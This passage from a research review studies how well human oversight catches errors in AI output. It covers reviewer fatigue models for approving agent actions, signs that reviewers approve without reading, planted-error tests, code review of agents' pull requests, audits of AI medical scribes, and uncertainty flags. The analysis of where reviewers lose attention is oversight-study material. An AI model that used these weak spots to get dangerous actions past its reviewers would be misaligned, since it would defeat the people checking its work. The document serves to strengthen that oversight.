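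r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. Someone with a capacity of 25 is perfect for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each one. By the 50th review they catch half of the dangerous actions, and from the 65th onwards they catch a fifth.

Raising the threshold tires the reviewer less but lets the guard approve more dangerous actions. Turan ran the model on 125 proposed actions to find the threshold that let the fewest dangerous ones pass.

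| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing about two thirds of the actions. This is because, once the reviewer is past capacity and until their reliability reaches its floor, each added review lowers the chance of catching each later dangerous action by 0.02. If ten dangerous actions are still to come before reliability reaches that floor, reviewing one more harmless action lets through an extra 0.2 dangerous actions on average. An action is worth sending to the reviewer only if its chance of being dangerous, times the reviewer's current reliability, is greater than the average number of extra dangerous actions that reviewing it would let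 through.

The benefit of sending less to the person depends entirely on the assumption that people tire. Turan acknowledges this and doesn't claim to have discovered the mechanism. When Turan ignored fatigue and counted a catastrophic miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to send the person almost everything.

None of the numbers come from observing human reviewers. Turan chose the shape of the curve, and one person labeled the 125 actions. Turan used three language-model personas to estimate how much reviewers would disagree about risk, and the personas agreed only moderately. About two thirds of the actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, a much higher share than in ordinary work. The modeled reviewer also never recovers, so 60 prompts spread over a week impair the reviewer as much as 60 in an hour.

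Anthropic's trial offers a rough check against real behavior. It supports a decline in the chance that a reviewer stops a dangerous request, from about 17% to about 5%, but contradicts the assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, with a dangerous one near the end. A person who reviews all 100 has about a 5% chance of stopping it. If a guard passes on only the 10 most suspicious requests and the dangerous one is among them, the person has about a 17% chance of stopping it. Sending fewer requests is therefore better if the guard includes the dangerous one more than about 29% of the time.

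If prompt volume caused the decline, even a mediocre guard could therefore improve on asking the person to approve every action. But a perfect guard would only raise the person's catch rate to 17%. On these numbers, fewer prompts would not solve most of the problem unless people also started reading the remaining ones.

### Noticing when reviewers stop reading

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest several signs that reviewers are approving an agent's actions without paying attention. Review time may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to rise when the agent's actions become more complex. Reviewers may disagree with the agent less often over time. They may also stop asking for more information when the stakes go up, which Mitchell and colleagues propose as a new measure. This is a position paper with no new data, so nobody yet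 knows how well these signs would identify an inattentive reviewer.

These changes can all have innocent explanations. Reviewers may disagree less because the agent has improved, or spend less time because they have learned which commands matter. They may also have moved their effort elsewhere. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe approval of individual actions as "already showing strain". They also cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. Counting only refusals would make these users look less attentive than they are.

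Planted errors avoid most of this ambiguity. Mitchell and colleagues propose inserting known mistakes into an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's trial did something similar once per tester. Repeating such tests during real work would directly measure how often reviewers catch planted errors, and might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare.

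However, telling a 17% catch rate from a 5% one with reasonable confidence would take about 100 planted errors early in people's sessions and another 100 late in them. A large company could collect that many across all its reviewers, but it couldn't judge one person from a handful of misses.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to improve their numbers instead of their reviewing. If a company rewards longer review times, people may leave prompts open longer without reading more. It is harder to score well on planted errors without reading carefully, but only if those errors resemble the mistakes the agent really makes.

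## Code review records: which AI changes get scrutiny and which turn out faulty

Unlike records of approval prompts, code repositories show what reviewers said about a change, when someone merged it and whether anyone fixed it later.

### The AIDev collection

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a collection that Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan released in 2025. It contains 932,791 pull requests that coding agents submitted on GitHub, a site where developers host code. Account names, labels and commit data show which agent wrote each one.

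Most studies use a subset of AIDev containing 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). It includes each pull request's title, description, changed files, comments, formal review decisions, and opening and closing times.

OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests in the subset, and Claude Code wrote only 459. Half of the subset's pull requests come from 22 projects, and one project contributed 8,913. An average over the whole subset therefore mostly reflects how a few busy projects use Codex. The data end in the summer of 2025, so they cover agents much weaker than today's.

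### Do security changes get more scrutiny?

Security is a good test of whether reviewers look where the stakes are high, because a small mistake in security code can expose a whole system. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched AIDev for pull requests that mentioned terms like "vulnerability" or "password". They read the 2,598 matches and kept the 1,293 that were about security.

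Reviewers seemed to treat security-related pull requests much more carefully. They merged 61.5% of the closed ones, compared with 77.3% of other closed pull requests. The median time from opening to closing was 3.92 hours for security-related pull requests and 0.11 hours (under seven minutes) for the rest. Security-related pull requests also received more comments, averaging 2.5 compared with 1.0. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers apply "heightened" scrutiny to security.

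However, the two groups come from different agents.

| Agent | Share about security | Security merged | Others merged | Gap in points | Median hours, security | Median hours, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14.6% | 58.6% | 73.6% | 15.0 | 5.13 | 1.71 |
| Copilot | 10.0% | 49.6% | 55.5% | 5.9 | 18.32 | 12.87 |
| Devin | 7.6% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 3.7 | 23.76 | 7.68 |
| Codex | 1.3% | 86.6% | 85.8% | −0.8 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
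| Cursor | 5.0% | 76.5% | 74.5% | −2.0 | 1.08 | 0.89 |

Codex wrote about two thirds of the non-security pull requests but only about 22% of the security ones. Copilot and Devin wrote about two thirds of the security ones, and reviewers merged only about half of their pull requests, whether or not they involved security. If the non-security pull requests had come from the five agents in the same proportions as the security ones, reviewers would have merged about 65% of them instead of 77%. The gap in merge rates between security and non-security pull requests would then be about 3.6 points instead of 15.8. Claude Code has the largest gap of any single agent, at 15 points, but this figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 67 security-related pull requests.

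With the mix of agents held equal, the drop in merge rate for security-related pull requests is about the same size for agents and people, whereas Siddiq and colleagues conclude that it is 3.7 times larger for agents. In projects from the same collection, reviewers merged 79.2% of people's security-related pull requests and 83.5% of their others, a gap of 4.3 points. Reviewers seem slightly more reluctant to accept security changes, but there is little sign that they are especially wary of AI-written ones. In the survey of code reviewers, respondents also said their standards for security code were strict whoever had written it.

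The difference in latency also shrinks when each agent is considered separately. Security-related pull requests stayed open 1.2 to 3.5 times as long as other pull requests, depending on the agent. The overall medians differ by a factor of about 36, mostly because Codex's pull requests close so quickly. The comment counts also combine all five agents, so the mix of agents may inflate the difference in comments too.

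A more basic limitation is that the study classified pull requests by their titles and descriptions. If an agent weakened a login check and described the change as a cleanup, the change would count as non-security. These are the changes whose stakes reviewers would underestimate most, and the study can't show how much scrutiny they get.

### Long descriptions and routine-looking changes

Security-related pull requests are also bigger, touching an average of 30 files compared with 15 for the others. Siddiq and colleagues tried to control for this by dividing all the closed pull requests into thirds by the length of their descriptions. In the shortest third, reviewers merged 86.4% of the security-related ones and 84.6% of the others, and the middle third looked almost the same. Reviewers were less likely to merge security-related ones only in the longest third (53.4% against 60.2%).

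Reviewers may be reacting to the size of the change rather than to security, but they could also be reacting to the wordy description or the agent's reputation. These data can't separate the three, partly because description length varies so much by agent. For security-related pull requests, the median description was 42 words for Codex, 336 for Copilot and 421 for Claude Code. The longest third of descriptions starts at 70 words, so it probably contains most of Copilot's work and much less of Codex's.

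Rejected security-related pull requests averaged 2,720 changed lines, against 1,873 for merged ones. Of the features the researchers tested, a long title had the strongest association with rejection, while a sensitive word such as "password" in the title made almost no difference. This is some evidence that large changes and wordy titles deter reviewers more than an alarming subject does. But the analysis covered only security-related pull requests, so it tests only whether naming the subject in the title matters.

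The type of security change had more effect on time to close. The median was 9.95 hours for new security features, 4.36 for dependency updates, 3.35 for vulnerability fixes and 0.86 for changes to configuration or compliance files. This last category includes access rules, where one wrong line can give strangers access to private data, so reviewers may be rushing through changes that look routine but are risky.

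There are less worrying explanations. Configuration changes may take less time to read, and Codex wrote about 38% of them but only about 21% of the new security features, so the mix of agents probably contributes too. The median was the shortest of the four categories, but the average was the longest, at 127 hours, so some configuration changes stayed open for a very long time. The study didn't measure the error rate of each category, so we can't tell whether 0.86 hours was too little.

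Another of the study's results isn't reliable evidence about reviewers until someone explains a discrepancy in its counts. Siddiq and colleagues sorted pull requests into four groups by whether they had a security-related intent and whether they took a security-related action. The merge rates were almost identical, between 62.5% and 63.5%, and the researchers infer that reviewers respond to the code rather than to the agent's stated motive. But the groups add up to 2,250 pull requests, even though the study confirmed only 1,293 as security-related and each should belong to only one group.

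### Why latency is not attention

The time between opening and closing a pull request consists mostly of waiting. A reviewer may be asleep, busy with other work or waiting for automated tests, and then spend one minute on the code.

A short latency can be misleading too, because people read some code before the pull request exists. Developers usually run Codex, Cursor and Claude Code themselves, so they can read the code first and merge it as soon as they open the pull request. Copilot typically works from an issue a maintainer has assigned to it and opens the pull request itself, so a person may first see the code hours later. Part of the difference between Codex's four minutes and Copilot's 18 hours may therefore reflect when people read the code rather than how carefully.

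Reviews can take longer even as reviewers comment on a smaller share of changes. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer by using AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests per active developer had roughly doubled, and so had the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Among those that did get a comment, the 90th-percentile review time rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114.

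Overall latency at the company later fell because more pull requests were bypassing human review and closing quickly, not because people reviewed faster. Latency alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of recovery.

### Pull requests that nobody comments on

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a person took part in the review at all, by counting the reviews and comments on all 33,596 pull requests in the AIDev subset.

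| Recorded review activity | Share of agents' pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| Only from AI reviewers | 22.7% |
| At least some from a person | 15.9% |

Of the agents' pull requests, 84% had no recorded human participation, but AI authorship may have little to do with this. In projects where the sample also included pull requests by people, the rate of human participation was nearly identical, at 30.1% for agents' pull requests and 30.8% for people's. In the remaining projects, the rate for agents' pull requests was only about 10%. The 84% therefore seems to come largely from projects that let agents submit a lot of work with little discussion.

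The comments themselves did differ. In the shared projects, about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests told an agent to do something, such as fix a formatting failure, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's pull requests. Someone who tells an agent to fix something has noticed a problem, but an automated check may have already pointed it out.

The 84% probably includes some pull requests that a person looked at, because Duma and colleagues had to count pull requests without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved them silently. Silent approval is common. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment. The 84% is thus closer to an upper limit on the share that no person reviewed. But a comment doesn't prove careful reading, since even "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counted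 as human review.

### Which merged changes needed fixing

Rejections are a poor guide to which changes were faulty. A maintainer may reject good code because someone else has already solved the problem. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. The paper instead examines what happened after pull requests were merged.

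In AIDev projects with at least 500 stars, they searched for bug fixes that were merged within 30 days of an earlier change and edited at least one of the same files. They found a possible fix for 22.9% of agents' merged changes. But two changes to the same file may be unrelated, so two researchers judged whether the later change really repaired the earlier one in a sample of pairs, and an AI model judged the rest. When the model identified a real fix, a person agreed 90% of the time. Only 4.5% of agents' merged changes had a verified fix.

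The comparison with people used a shorter period that both groups covered, in which 3.68% of agents' merges and 2.34% of people's needed a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents' changes therefore probably contained more errors that surfaced quickly, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

Over the whole sample, changes that later needed a fix got slightly less scrutiny before merging than changes that didn't. If you picked one of each at random, the one that didn't need a fix would have had more review activity about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. The difference in time under review was about as small.

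Within a single project, the pattern reversed. Among merges that changed the same number of files, those with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Merges with ten times as many commits (saved steps of work) had 6.1 times the odds. Time under review had no clear effect.

The reversal suggests that projects with light review have more faulty merges, while reviewers within a project give more attention to the changes more likely to be faulty. If so, they look roughly where the errors are but don't catch all of them. Another possible explanation is that important code gets both more comments before merging and more repairs afterwards, even if its error rate is ordinary. AI reviewers also write most of the comments on agents' pull requests, so more review activity doesn't necessarily mean more human effort.

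Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes, at 5.5% of merges, compared with 3.7% for Devin and 3.5% for Copilot. A different way of finding errors gives a different ranking, so these figures don't establish that hasty review lets errors through, even though Codex's pull requests also merge fastest.

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined 1,210 agent-written bug fixes that maintainers of Python projects had merged. They used SonarQube, which looks for problems in code without running it, to check each project before and after the fix. Codex introduced new issues least often, in 13% of its fixes, compared with 21% for Copilot and 26% for Devin. Most of the differences between agents came from the size of their changes, and the differences per thousand changed lines weren't statistically significant.

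Across all the agents, 190 of the fixes (16%) introduced at least one issue. Of the 1,190 issues, 1,059 were "code smells", such as repeated text, which make code harder to maintain but not necessarily wrong. Another 83 were security-sensitive passages that deserved a closer look. Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube gave 41 of these its highest severity rating. Almost half of the bugs were calls to a function with the wrong number of arguments, which typically makes a Python program stop with an error when it reaches that line.

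The study didn't compare agents with people, so it can't show that agents introduce more of these issues. It shows maintainers merged some serious errors that a standard tool could have found. But the tool would probably miss an error like the one in the gym's billing function, which ran without problems but ignored refunds. Whether a change passes or fails SonarQube doesn't settle whether it will later need a fix.

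### A company where the extra fixes disappeared

He and colleagues also looked for signs that AI-written code needed more repairs and didn't find any, although one comparison at first seemed to show some. It compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, controlling for size. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of merging a pull request that the company had labeled as AI-written than after merging other pull requests.

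But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. Errors in the earlier code wouldn't cause that, so new features serve as a placebo test. Developers seem to have been busier in general after AI-written pull requests, without spending a larger share of their effort on repairs. In the paper, the effects on fixes and features differ by 0.3 points (p = 0.78), and by 0.6 points over 14 days (p = 0.63). The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise either.

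This result is compatible with the open-source one, though the two seem to conflict. In the open-source projects, agents' merges needed a verified fix 1.3 points more often than people's. The p-value for the company's seven-day difference implies a 95% interval from roughly −1.8 to +2.4 points, which includes an effect of that size.

The company measure is also much coarser. For 45.5% of pull requests, the author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but the researchers couldn't see whether the fix touched the same files. This matters because four in five possible fixes in the open-source study turned out not to be real ones, even though they did share a file.

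The placebo is still a reason for caution about the open-source figures. Verifying each fix rules out unrelated work, but not the possibility that people who use agents repair their code sooner. If they do, more of their fixes will fall within the 30 days, and their code will look worse than code that has just as many errors but is repaired more slowly.

### Why later fixes undercount errors

The rate of later fixes can understate how many errors review missed. For an error to count in the open-source study, somebody has to notice it, work out what caused it and merge a repair within 30 days. The repair also has to edit at least one of the same files as the original change and be labelled a bug fix in AIDev. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore treat their rates as minimums.

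Some errors stay in the code even when a tool could find them. The same paper cites research by Liu and colleagues, whose automated analysis found that 22.7% of the issues AI had introduced were still in the latest version of the code.

The undercount probably varies across the code, which can distort comparisons. Suppose 5% of changes to a login page and 5% of changes to a rarely used export function contain an error. If users run into 90% of the login errors within a month, but only 10% of the export errors, the recorded fix rates will be 4.5% and 0.5%. A manager who used these rates to direct reviewers would send them to the login page and leave the export function alone, although both are equally error-prone. This could be sensible if errors in the export function do little harm, but if the function produces a company's annual tax return, nobody may notice an error until it has already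 done harm.

### Bugs caught before and after merging

Comparing the bugs reviewers caught with those they missed could show whether some kinds of error get past people more often. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected both from 98 open-source projects. They identified caught bugs from review comments that led to a correction before merging. They identified missed bugs from later fixes, tracing the faulty lines back to the pull request that introduced them. The pull requests date from 2015 to 2026, so people wrote many of them.

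The researchers then gave each original pull request to AI reviewers, without saying whether it contained a bug. The table shows how often the known bug was among a reviewer's top five findings.

| AI reviewer | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people found after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

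All the models did worse on the bugs that human reviewers had missed, so these bugs are probably harder to recognize, not just missed through fatigue. But the best model found almost two thirds of them, so most could be found from the pull request and the surrounding code. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, though, and Claude Opus 5 reported six or seven findings per pull request. A human reviewer who reported that many findings might also have caught more bugs.

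Yang and colleagues compare human and AI reviewers statistically, though they don't directly tally the two sets by type or location. People were relatively better at catching maintainability problems (odds ratio 2.70) and relatively worse at catching reliability problems (0.59) and severe bugs (0.45). AI reviewers' odds of catching a bug were 1.9 times as high if it was severe. Multiplying this by 0.45 suggests that people were about as likely to catch a severe bug as a mild one, so higher stakes didn't appear to raise their catch rate.

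That conclusion may be an artifact of how bugs come to light. If a severe bug gets past review, someone will probably report it, and it will enter the data as a miss. If a mild one gets through, users may put up with it or never notice, and the data will contain only the mild bugs that reviewers caught. This would make reviewers look worse at catching severe bugs than they are, and better at catching maintainability problems, since users rarely complain that code is hard to read.

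Only 46% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. To recognize the others, a reviewer had to know the project, look at other files or run the code. In 800 similar tasks from a large company's private repositories, only 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. A reviewer who reads every changed line carefully may therefore still be unable to see the error.

AI reviewers often miss a bug even when they look in the right file. The six strongest opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of their reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model approved a condition that didn't do what it was supposed to, because the pull request's description and a comment in the code both stated the intended behavior.

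## Audits of documents: errors that consist of something missing

More than half of those bugs were invisible in the changed lines, but each was somewhere in the project. An *omission*, by contrast, is an error that consists of something missing, so no passage of the output looks wrong. An AI-written medical note that leaves out a penicillin allergy reads as smoothly as a note about a patient who has none.

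An independent audit can find omissions because it starts from the source. A doctor reviewing a draft note usually compares it with what they remember of the visit. An auditor goes through the transcript and checks whether the note records what the patient and doctor said, so the auditor can count errors the doctor never suspected. But a good note leaves out most of a conversation, so the count depends on what the auditor thinks the note should include.

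### Three AI scribes under audit

AI scribes draft a note from a consultation for the clinician to edit and sign. *One note in three* audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, none of which involved a real patient. An AI model searched each of the 565 notes twelve times, usually for one type of error at a time, and proposed 5,898 errors that it rated as important. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 findings, which covered roughly 265 distinct errors.

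At least one error remained in 31.3% of the notes. The figure is 24.8% without invented names, sexes and dates, which a patient's record might have prevented. Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings, a smaller share than wrong statements (33.5%) or additions (29.3%). In one case, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but left out the diagnosis.

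Most errors in the earlier audits cited in the census were omissions. They made up 54% and 83% of errors for the two products that Biro and colleagues tested, 76% across the five that Anderson and colleagues tested, and 86% for notes that Kernberg and colleagues generated with ChatGPT-4.

The census's lower share doesn't show that scribes now omit less, because its standard for counting omissions was particularly strict. It counted a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note, even under the wrong heading. The panel upheld only 6.1% of candidates from the search for omissions, compared with 24.6% from the search for fabrications. Reviewers can check a fabrication by looking for it in the transcript, but to check an omission they must also decide whether the note needed the fact. If the panel had upheld both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest class.

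To measure how much the standard mattered, the researchers compared four ways of judging 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes. The strict instruction was to refute an error if there was any defensible way to. The lenient one was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected.

| Who judged, and how | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with an error | Omissions as a share of errors |
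|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| Gentler model, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Harsher model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The same notes could therefore have produced a figure of nearly every note instead of one in three. Two clinicians seem to have preferred a standard closer to the lenient one. They reviewed 13 possible errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real. But they may have been too easily persuaded, since they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in these sessions.

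The share of omissions changed much less, and stayed well below 54% under every standard. Differences in what auditors look for may explain more of the gap with the earlier audits. Kernberg and colleagues' experts started from a list of what each note should contain, which is a good way to find omissions. The census relied on AI models to propose errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that such models are poor at noticing omissions, using a benchmark built by the same team.

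### What clinicians change before signing

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors to assess 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. They reported that 18% of the notes omitted information, close to the census's 15.4%, and 11.5% contained invented information. The doctors rated omissions as potentially serious less often than inventions (7 of 64, or 11%, compared with 9 of 41, or 22%). These ratings cover only the omissions that the doctors noticed.

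The doctors in this pilot changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 15% of drafts untouched. This light editing doesn't show that they were careless, because 68% of the assessed notes had no reported problem. If those notes were typical, doctors edited at least half of all drafts with no reported error of the kinds the survey asked about, so the amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors doctors catch.

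Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements in 200 edited notes (*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*). About 40% of the edited passages involved tests, procedures or orders, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, so clinicians do edit the subjects where auditors find serious errors. But the researchers didn't have the recordings, so they couldn't tell which edits fixed a mistake or how many mistakes remained.

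Clinicians mostly add text in some settings and mostly cut it in others. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that doctors added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted 2,274, though these totals don't match the reported length of the final notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mainly deleted, condensed and rephrased text.

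Even added text doesn't prove that a clinician caught an omission. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 encounters from a scribe product. Several of the researchers work for the product's vendor or interned there. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the AI's input didn't support. For example, a doctor may have added a laboratory result that nobody mentioned during the visit, so the scribe couldn't have known about it.

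Interviews suggest that clinicians notice an omission when they already know that the item belongs in the note, especially when someone else will look for it. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians, of whom 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record and 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements. A neurosurgeon made sure that the history included the weeks of physical therapy that an insurer required before approving an operation. Others added symptoms that the patient had denied having. Stakes that feel high can therefore draw attention even to missing text, but probably more reliably to items that an insurer requires than to an unusual remark by the patient.

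*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing an audit with doctors' edits. Six emergency doctors in Seoul each edited AI drafts of 50 discharge notes, and an audit of the drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the invention. The researchers didn't check whether the doctors restored the omissions, but they did check 36 notes that the same doctors had written without AI, and 21 lacked the same item as the AI draft.

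Song and colleagues take this to mean that the missing details weren't critical to safety. That may be right, but doctors and the AI could also tend to overlook the same things. Independent raters who didn't know which notes had been edited scored the edited notes as slightly less complete than the unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5) and slightly less correct, but more concise. Some of the editing may therefore have removed useful information.

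Experts disagree about whether omissions are harder for people to catch. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, warns that they may be, because the reader has to notice that something is absent. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors. No study here compares the errors auditors find with those the signing clinician fixes in the same real notes, and the census didn't measure this either.

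### Fabricated cases and missing ones

Doctors can at least compare a note with their memory of the visit, but a lawyer who asks an AI to research a legal question may not know what the answer should include. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation in a legal database, but that nothing in the text shows that the AI missed a controlling authority (a decision the court must follow). The lawyer can find the missing authority only by redoing the research.

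Williams concludes that reading the output can't satisfy the duty of review, even in principle. This goes slightly too far, since a specialist will often notice that the leading case is missing. But such omissions are a serious problem for lawyers working outside their field and for people representing themselves.

Fabricated citations in AI-assisted court filings have attracted more attention than missing authorities. A court sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing fictitious cases, and a public database now lists more than 2,200 incidents of AI hallucination. A model rule that New York's court system adopted in 2026 calls for people to "carefully review" AI-assisted filings, but specifically mentions "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". One New York judge, however, has called the neglect of controlling appellate decisions a major problem in AI-generated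 filings.

No data show whether sanctions have drawn lawyers' checking toward citations and away from omissions. Such a shift is plausible, because courts can sanction a lawyer for an invented case, and the automation experiments on accountability suggested that people are more careful about whatever they have to answer for. But Williams found that existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail, not how severe the errors are or how easily people detect them. Showing a shift would also require data on how lawyers divide their time.

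Sanctions haven't even ensured that lawyers check citations. Williams gives the example of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material although the firm's rules required staff to check AI output independently.

Lawyers might also favour checking citations even without any threat of sanctions, because it takes little time. Suppose a brief has a 2% chance of containing a fabricated case, which a 20-minute check would always catch. It also has a 10% chance of missing an important authority, which four hours of research would find half the time. If both errors do equal harm, the citation check prevents almost five times as much expected harm per hour, even though the omission is five times as likely. A sensible lawyer would therefore check the citations first and might not have time left to look for missing authorities.

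The other side's lawyer may find some of the remaining omissions, because they have a reason to cite a missing case that helps their own client. They have no reason to mention a missing case that would have hurt that client, so an omission of that kind may never be discovered.

An experiment could separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of the effort that checking takes. Lawyers would review drafts that each contained one fabricated citation and lacked one controlling case, and half of them would first read about recent sanctions. If that half found more fabrications but fewer missing cases than the others, reading about sanctions would have shifted their attention rather than increased it.

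### Broad concerns and technical errors in scientific papers

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared the official human peer reviews of 70 machine-learning papers with comments from three AI review systems. The comparison gives some evidence about what people and AI systems comment on when they read the same document. The papers date from 2021 and 2022, so this evidence is more about reviewing in general than about checking AI output.

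| Subject of the comment | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 39% | 61% |
| The paper as a whole, such as its novelty | 80% | 20% |
| Notation and other surface details | 39% | 61% |
| Claims | 38% | 62% |
| Mathematics | 35% | 65% |
| Experiments | 32% | 68% |

People's share of the paper-level comments was about twice their share of all comments. The AI systems' lean toward technical errors was much weaker. They were somewhat overrepresented in comments on experiments and mathematics, but their share of comments on notation was the same as their share of all comments.

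The pattern in the human reviews fits the idea that stakes guide attention. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people were concentrating on high-level concerns such as novelty, and correcting a paper's equations won't rescue it if its main idea isn't new. But there are several other explanations. The prompt for one of the AI systems listed specific things to check, including formulas, notation and overstated claims. The same system put its overall assessment in a separate section, which the researchers set aside. Every AI comment also had to quote a passage, which is hard to do when criticizing a whole paper. Human reviewers had to discuss novelty because they were helping to decide whether to accept the paper.

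Effort may matter too, because a person can doubt a paper's novelty after reading the introduction but may need hours to check a proof. The comments also don't show what people read. A reviewer who worked through every equation and found no mistakes would leave no comment about them.

AI reviewers can also miss omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. One was a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they reported only the ones that worked. Litvak tested no human reviewers and doesn't say how many of the errors were deletions, so the result doesn't show whether people would have done better or what share of omissions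 the AI systems caught.

Fox and colleagues measured the difficulty more directly by removing one fact from some medical notes and adding or altering one in others. They tested whether AI judges scored the flawed note below the intact version. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among judges didn't produce usable detection.

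It helped to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. One method that did this flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes, while another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both have a d′ of about 1.2, so the second method mainly has a lower threshold for flagging a note. Both still missed most omissions, including those where the note mentioned the missing fact again under another heading. A human reviewer could work from the same kind of list, but someone would have to write it from the source, which takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

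## Uncertainty flags: do they send reviewers to the right places?

An *uncertainty flag* marks an output, or part of one, that a model or detector rates as likely to be wrong, for example by highlighting a date in a summary. It takes less work than a list of facts from the source. Flags depend on the estimated chance of error rather than how alarming the subject is, so they could redirect reviewers who check where the stakes feel high. They could also lead reviewers to neglect whatever has no flag.

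### Four ways to make a flag

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for each possible next token. The simplest flags mark places where no token was clearly the most probable. Kaltchenko (2025), in *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, measures this with entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible tokens and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and about 0.08 bits when one has a probability of 99% and another 1%. Kaltchenko averaged it over short stretches of text and marked those with the highest averages. In a small set of research pages that GPT-4o had transcribed from scans, most of the errors fell inside the marked stretches.

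Token-based flags suit transcription, because a blurred symbol both spreads out the probabilities and makes an error likely. In other writing, the probabilities may spread out just because several words fit equally well. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that correctly calls Marie Curie a Polish physicist but dates her Nobel Prize to 1901 instead of 1903. A token-based flag may mark "physicist" only because other words would also fit.

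A second method is to put the same question to the model several times and flag the answer if the replies differ in meaning. This takes 10 to 20 times as much computing. A third is to ask the model how confident it is, which works even when the developer doesn't disclose token probabilities. A fourth is to use a separate error detector, such as a *probe*, a small network that learns to recognize errors from the language model's internal activity.

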